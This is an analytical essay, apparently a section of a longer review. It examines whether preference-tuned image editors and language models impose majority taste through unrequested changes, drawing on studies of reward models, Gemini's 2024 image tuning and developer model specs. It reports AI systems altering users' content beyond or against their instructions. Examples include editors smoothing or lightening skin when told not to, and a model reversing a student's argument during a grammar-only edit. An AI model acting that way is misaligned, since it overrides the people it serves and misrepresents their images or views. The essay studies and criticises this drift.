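Tuning can turn a mild majority taste into a nearly universal result. Suppose that, before tuning, an editor smooths a woman's skin once for every four times it leaves her skin alone, so the odds are 0.25. If 60% of raters prefer the smoother version, the rewards differ by about 0.41. With β at 0.1, tuning raises the odds to about 15, and the editor smooths her skin 94% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the original.

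Lost detail and averaging could produce much the same smooth, typical faces even if the model was never trained on a reward. The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is to compare a model before and after tuning, as Guo and colleagues did with image generators.

### The case against a universal aesthetic

Guo and colleagues took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and had an AI model add two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting. Each generator made one picture from each plain caption and one from its altered version. The researchers scored both pictures with the reward model HPSv3. If a generator follows the altered caption, the second picture should score much lower than the first.

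| Generator | Tuning | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | Starting model | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | FLUX.1 dev tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting model | 5.2 |
| GenEval version | Tuned to follow prompts | 4.9 |
| PickScore version | Tuned with PickScore | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Commercial model | 9.4 |

DanceFlux and the PickScore version were originally trained on the same pictures as their starting models, so those pictures can't explain the smaller falls. Tuning for prompt-following made little difference. But HPSv3 is itself one of the reward models under criticism, and a second check, in which a VLM judged which picture better fitted the altered caption, gave mixed results. For DanceFlux, the picture drawn from that caption fitted it no better than the other picture about 64% of the time. The PickScore version did not do significantly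 worse than its starting model (p = 0.57), so its tuning may have made pictures prettier without making it worse at following the request.

Another test is relevant to the beaming smile an editor gave Mischa Anouk Smith. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 prompts with a blank for an emotion and used BLIP, a program that matches pictures to text, to score the generated faces. FLUX.1 dev scored about the same for happy faces (0.50) and angry ones (0.51), while DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces and only 0.27 for angry ones. Editors tuned in a similar way might add smiles to neutral faces, though this experiment didn't test editing.

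HPSv3 has a similar bias. When the prompt described an angry person, it scored the angry picture higher only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. This may be partly because its developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs of pictures with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. These filters remove many of the disagreements in which unusual tastes would show up.

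Guo and colleagues compare such scores to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple number replaces a rich value, as when someone pursues a step count instead of health. They also warn of "reversed alignment", in which users adapt their taste to the model's output.

They answer two objections. The first is that the altered captions ask for technical flaws, not art. They reply that most of the qualities, such as mood and brightness, are matters of style, and that artists even use blur on purpose. The second is that it is sensible for a model to default to what most people like. They accept that a model may do this, but insist that it should follow a user's explicit request for something else.

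This concession matters for edited photographs. Someone who types "a woman walking a dog" has left the woman's face to the default, but someone who uploads a photograph has already specified the face. Guo and colleagues' own principle therefore implies that majority taste should not influence how that face looks.

The paper appears to have no published rebuttal. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* builds on it, adding that attractiveness is the strongest influence on reward scores for faces. It also proposes a narrower remedy. Guo and colleagues want models to serve many tastes, while the later paper proposes that scores depend on attractiveness only when the prompt refers to it.

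Some of the results also support critics of the position paper. Nano Banana followed the altered captions best, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes conventionally good pictures, so a model can produce polished pictures by default and still follow unusual requests. The paper also oversimplifies the causes of bias by attributing demographic bias mainly to training pictures and aesthetic bias to preference tuning. StyleGAN2 had no preference tuning, yet two of three scoring programs rated its faces as more attractive than its training photographs, and Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward models could change a person's apparent race.

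In the training pictures, what is common is also hard to separate from what people consider better. People delete bad photographs, retouch good ones and publish the most flattering, and developers then filter what is left by aesthetic score. A model that only copied the most common faces would still be copying many people's judgements about which pictures were worth keeping or publishing.

There is good evidence that judgements of what is better cause part of the lean toward attractiveness in generated faces. The case is weaker for edited photographs. The clearest trend in edits is toward lighter skin, but pale skin was not among the five strongest correlates of any reward model's scores in the tests by Mannering and colleagues.

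### Without the request, or against it

Acting against a user's request is a more serious charge than unrequested lightening, which is only a change the user didn't ask for. In the "unattractive face" experiment, optimising for a reward model's score overrode the prompt, but the researchers chose to optimise for that score.

Another example in the same paper suggests that this bias doesn't always affect the finished image. The researchers had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw an attractive face, then gave a blurred copy to GPT-Image-2, a much newer OpenAI model, and asked for an unattractive face. GPT-Image-2 followed the instruction, but four reward models scored the older model's picture higher, despite its misshapen irises and overly smooth skin.

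Results for editors are mixed. When researchers added a description of the person's appearance to the instruction, FLUX.2-dev changed the apparent race of non-White people much less, so a clear request can at least partly override that tendency. The commercial editors Ilyosbekov tested changed skin even when told not to, but they may have been unable to reproduce it exactly.

Another objection is that many users would endorse the change. Liking an edit is different from requesting it, but smoother skin is less of an imposition on someone who would have agreed to it than on someone who would have refused. However, approval after the fact is weaker evidence if the reversed alignment that Guo and colleagues describe is real, because the model would then have helped form the taste by which users judge it. Guo and colleagues offer no experiment on this. A developer could find out what users want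 by offering the enhancement as a choice.

### Two accounts of a value

On a functional account, a system has a value if it reliably favours one kind of outcome over another that is otherwise equally good, because its training rewarded that outcome. The system doesn't need to understand or want anything. An image-editing model would value attractiveness in this sense if its training reward led it to keep choosing the prettier of two equally faithful edits across many people and instructions.

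A more demanding account of having values requires the system to represent what it values, pursue it by different means and weigh it against other aims. Some versions also require the system to care. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom.

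No evidence shows that an image editor has a value in the demanding sense. A tendency to produce whatever scores well may involve no idea of beauty. Researchers could test part of this by looking inside the network for a pattern of activity that tracks attractiveness. Finding one would not be enough, because a model that can draw "a beautiful woman" on request probably has such a pattern. The pattern would also have to be active when the model is told to add a hat, and suppressing it would have to stop the unrequested changes without affecting the hat.

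In another test, a developer would prevent an editor from smoothing skin and check whether it made faces more attractive in some other way. If it began to reshape jaws instead, this would suggest that attractiveness was the goal. If the other features stayed as they were, the smoothing was probably a separate tendency.

On the demanding account, the objection that a scoring habit is too thin to be a value is therefore convincing. But a device with no values can still impose someone else's. A landlord who locks a thermostat at 17 degrees, for example, uses it to impose a choice on the tenants. Similarly, an image model could pass on the taste of its raters or developers.

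A landlord chooses the temperature, so the comparison works less well for drift that nobody chose. Someone who clicked on the nicer of two pictures did not decide that strangers' holiday photos should show better-looking people. It is still fair to say that the drift is imposed on users, even though nobody intended it. Developers are responsible for this side effect once they know about it and could reduce it.

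On the functional account, the appropriate response to drift is to audit models and train them with better rewards. Treating drift as a sign that a model has goals of its own would require evidence of the demanding kind, which the studies of faces do not provide.

### Separating a preference from a default

Several tests could show whether a lean is a learned preference or a statistical default, meaning that the model fills in whatever is typical.

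| Test | Result expected from a learned preference | Result expected from a statistical default |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model before and after preference tuning | The lean appears or grows | The lean stays about the same |
| Request opposite changes of similar difficulty | The editor does worse at the less favoured one | It does about equally well at both |
| Edit a large, sharp face and a small copy of it | The lean remains in the large face | The lean shrinks when little detail is lost |
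| Edit faces that raters already find very attractive | Ratings hold steady or rise | Ratings fall toward the average |
| Tune again with the reward reversed | The lean reverses | The lean hardly changes |

The second test needs a pair of opposite requests because failure to follow a single instruction is weak evidence of a learned preference. An editor might fail to "keep the wrinkles" only because it draws fine texture badly. A preference becomes more likely if the editor removes wrinkles well but adds deep ones poorly. That difference could still arise because the training data contained few wrinkled faces, which would make them harder for the model to draw. Comparing the model before and after tuning avoids this problem because both versions learned from the same original pictures.

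DanceFlux's difficulty drawing angry faces meets two of these tests, since the starting model drew angry and happy faces about equally well. In experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues, lowering the reward also helped preserve people's apparent race. Both results come from generated pictures, but a developer with both versions of an editor could test edited photographs by running the same hat instruction and null edits on each.

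### Google's 2024 Gemini images

Developers sometimes tune a model to favor certain results on purpose. In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's generation of images of people after some were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. A user who asked for someone walking a dog, for example, might not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", including some historical scenes. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff it was "completely unacceptable" that some of the tool's responses had shown bias.

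This case fits the four premises better than beauty drift does. Gemini's pictures leaned toward variety because Google decided this would be better for users. They did so without a request in ordinary scenes and against the request in some specific ones. We also don't need to ask whether Gemini valued diversity, because Google valued it and said so.

Deliberate decisions to favor attractiveness are harder to find. The Qwen Team's portrait reward is one, but it applies to pictures generated from text. Most of the other evidence suggests that the drift comes from raters' habits, which developers may not have noticed.

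Someone who objects to Gemini's added diversity because users didn't ask for it has the same reason to object to unrequested lightening, even if they find one change more sympathetic than the other.

When Gemini generated a person walking a dog, it had to give that person some appearance, but an editing model can stay neutral by leaving the face as it is. It is therefore easier to argue that a model is imposing a value when it edits an image than when it generates one, even though most of the evidence about learned preferences comes from generation.

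### Unrequested changes to a user's writing

Language models can also change more than a user asks. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original essays and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

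They then converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings from before and after revision. The models' revisions shifted the embeddings in a common direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits, whereas the students' own revisions caused smaller shifts in various directions.

In one example, a student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the student's reason, which then contradicted the conclusion.

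An image editor has to rebuild a face from a compressed copy, so lost detail is one possible explanation for the changes it makes. That explanation doesn't apply when a language model rewrites a sentence that needed no correction, because the model receives every word and can repeat the sentence exactly.

The model could still be averaging, by moving essays toward typical prose. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the revised essays fell in a region where none of their human-written essays did, which counts against a pull toward the average student essay. But 86 student essays are a narrow sample, and many newspaper columns might fall in the same region.

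The expert comments may also explain some of the changes in content. They covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that received them with a grammar-only instruction had two conflicting requests. A null edit, which asks the model to return the essay unchanged, would help measure what it alters when it has no reason to change anything.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let about half of them use a language model. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were much more likely to stay neutral. Those people chose how much to use it, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. This part of the study also resembles text-to-image generation more than editing, because the model often had no original text to edit.

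The essay study therefore provides at least as strong evidence as the portrait studies that the drift has a consistent direction and that the changes go beyond the request. It doesn't compare models before and after preference tuning, so it doesn't show whether the direction came from judgements of what is better.

### What companies tell their models about intent

Developers' rules already discourage this kind of change. According to Askell and colleagues, Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request, so if it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should mention them but not necessarily fix them. An image editor that worked this way would add the hat and leave the person's teeth unchanged, though it might offer to whiten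 them.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. The update also includes guidance on how models should use past conversations and other context to judge what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

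The Spec also limits this freedom. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may raise something the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as a choice the user has made. By this standard, a model could not justify adding the new smile on the grounds that people would have liked it anyway.

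Mowshowitz also reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a principle that users can override. An unrequested change to a face is a side effect in the ordinary sense, but applying the principle to pictures is an inference.

It is less clear how far these rules cover images. OpenAI (2025) described the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec as covering "the models that power OpenAI's products", which would include image models. The 2026 announcement refers just as broadly to "our models". Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access Claude models but not all of its specialised ones, and its examples of interpreting intent involve words, essays and code.

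Even if the rules apply, they may not affect the part of the system that causes the drift. A language model can follow a rule about intent when it interprets "add a dalmatian" and passes on a faithful instruction, but the image network can still redraw the face.

OpenAI's explanation of the Model Spec includes another reason for models to follow instructions. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Aesthetic drift raises a milder form of this concern. A company could accidentally enforce a rule about how people's faces should look by training on the pictures its raters preferred, even if it would never publish such a rule.

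### From faces to other domains

The method of measuring drift also works for other kinds of editing. Edited essays, recordings and computer programs all have an original to compare against, so an evaluator can use narrow instructions, null edits and signed changes. Tuning probably has the same effect there too, because the formula for the odds applies to sentences as well as pictures. If raters share a mild preference for some feature, strong tuning can make that feature appear in nearly every output.

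The direction of drift in an image editor doesn't predict its direction in a language model, even one from the same company, because different raters judged different material. An editor that lightens skin therefore provides no evidence about a language model's political or moral leanings. Nor does a finding that essays become more neutral predict how an image editor will change faces.

Unrequested changes to faces and to writing also cause different harms. A changed face affects a person who may not be the user and may never have agreed to the edit. When the edit lightens skin, it also follows an old social hierarchy, which a preference for longer sentences does not. A changed essay can misstate what its author believes, but the author can read it and restore the original wording. A portrait has no words to compare, and a slightly narrower nose is easier to miss than a reversed argument.
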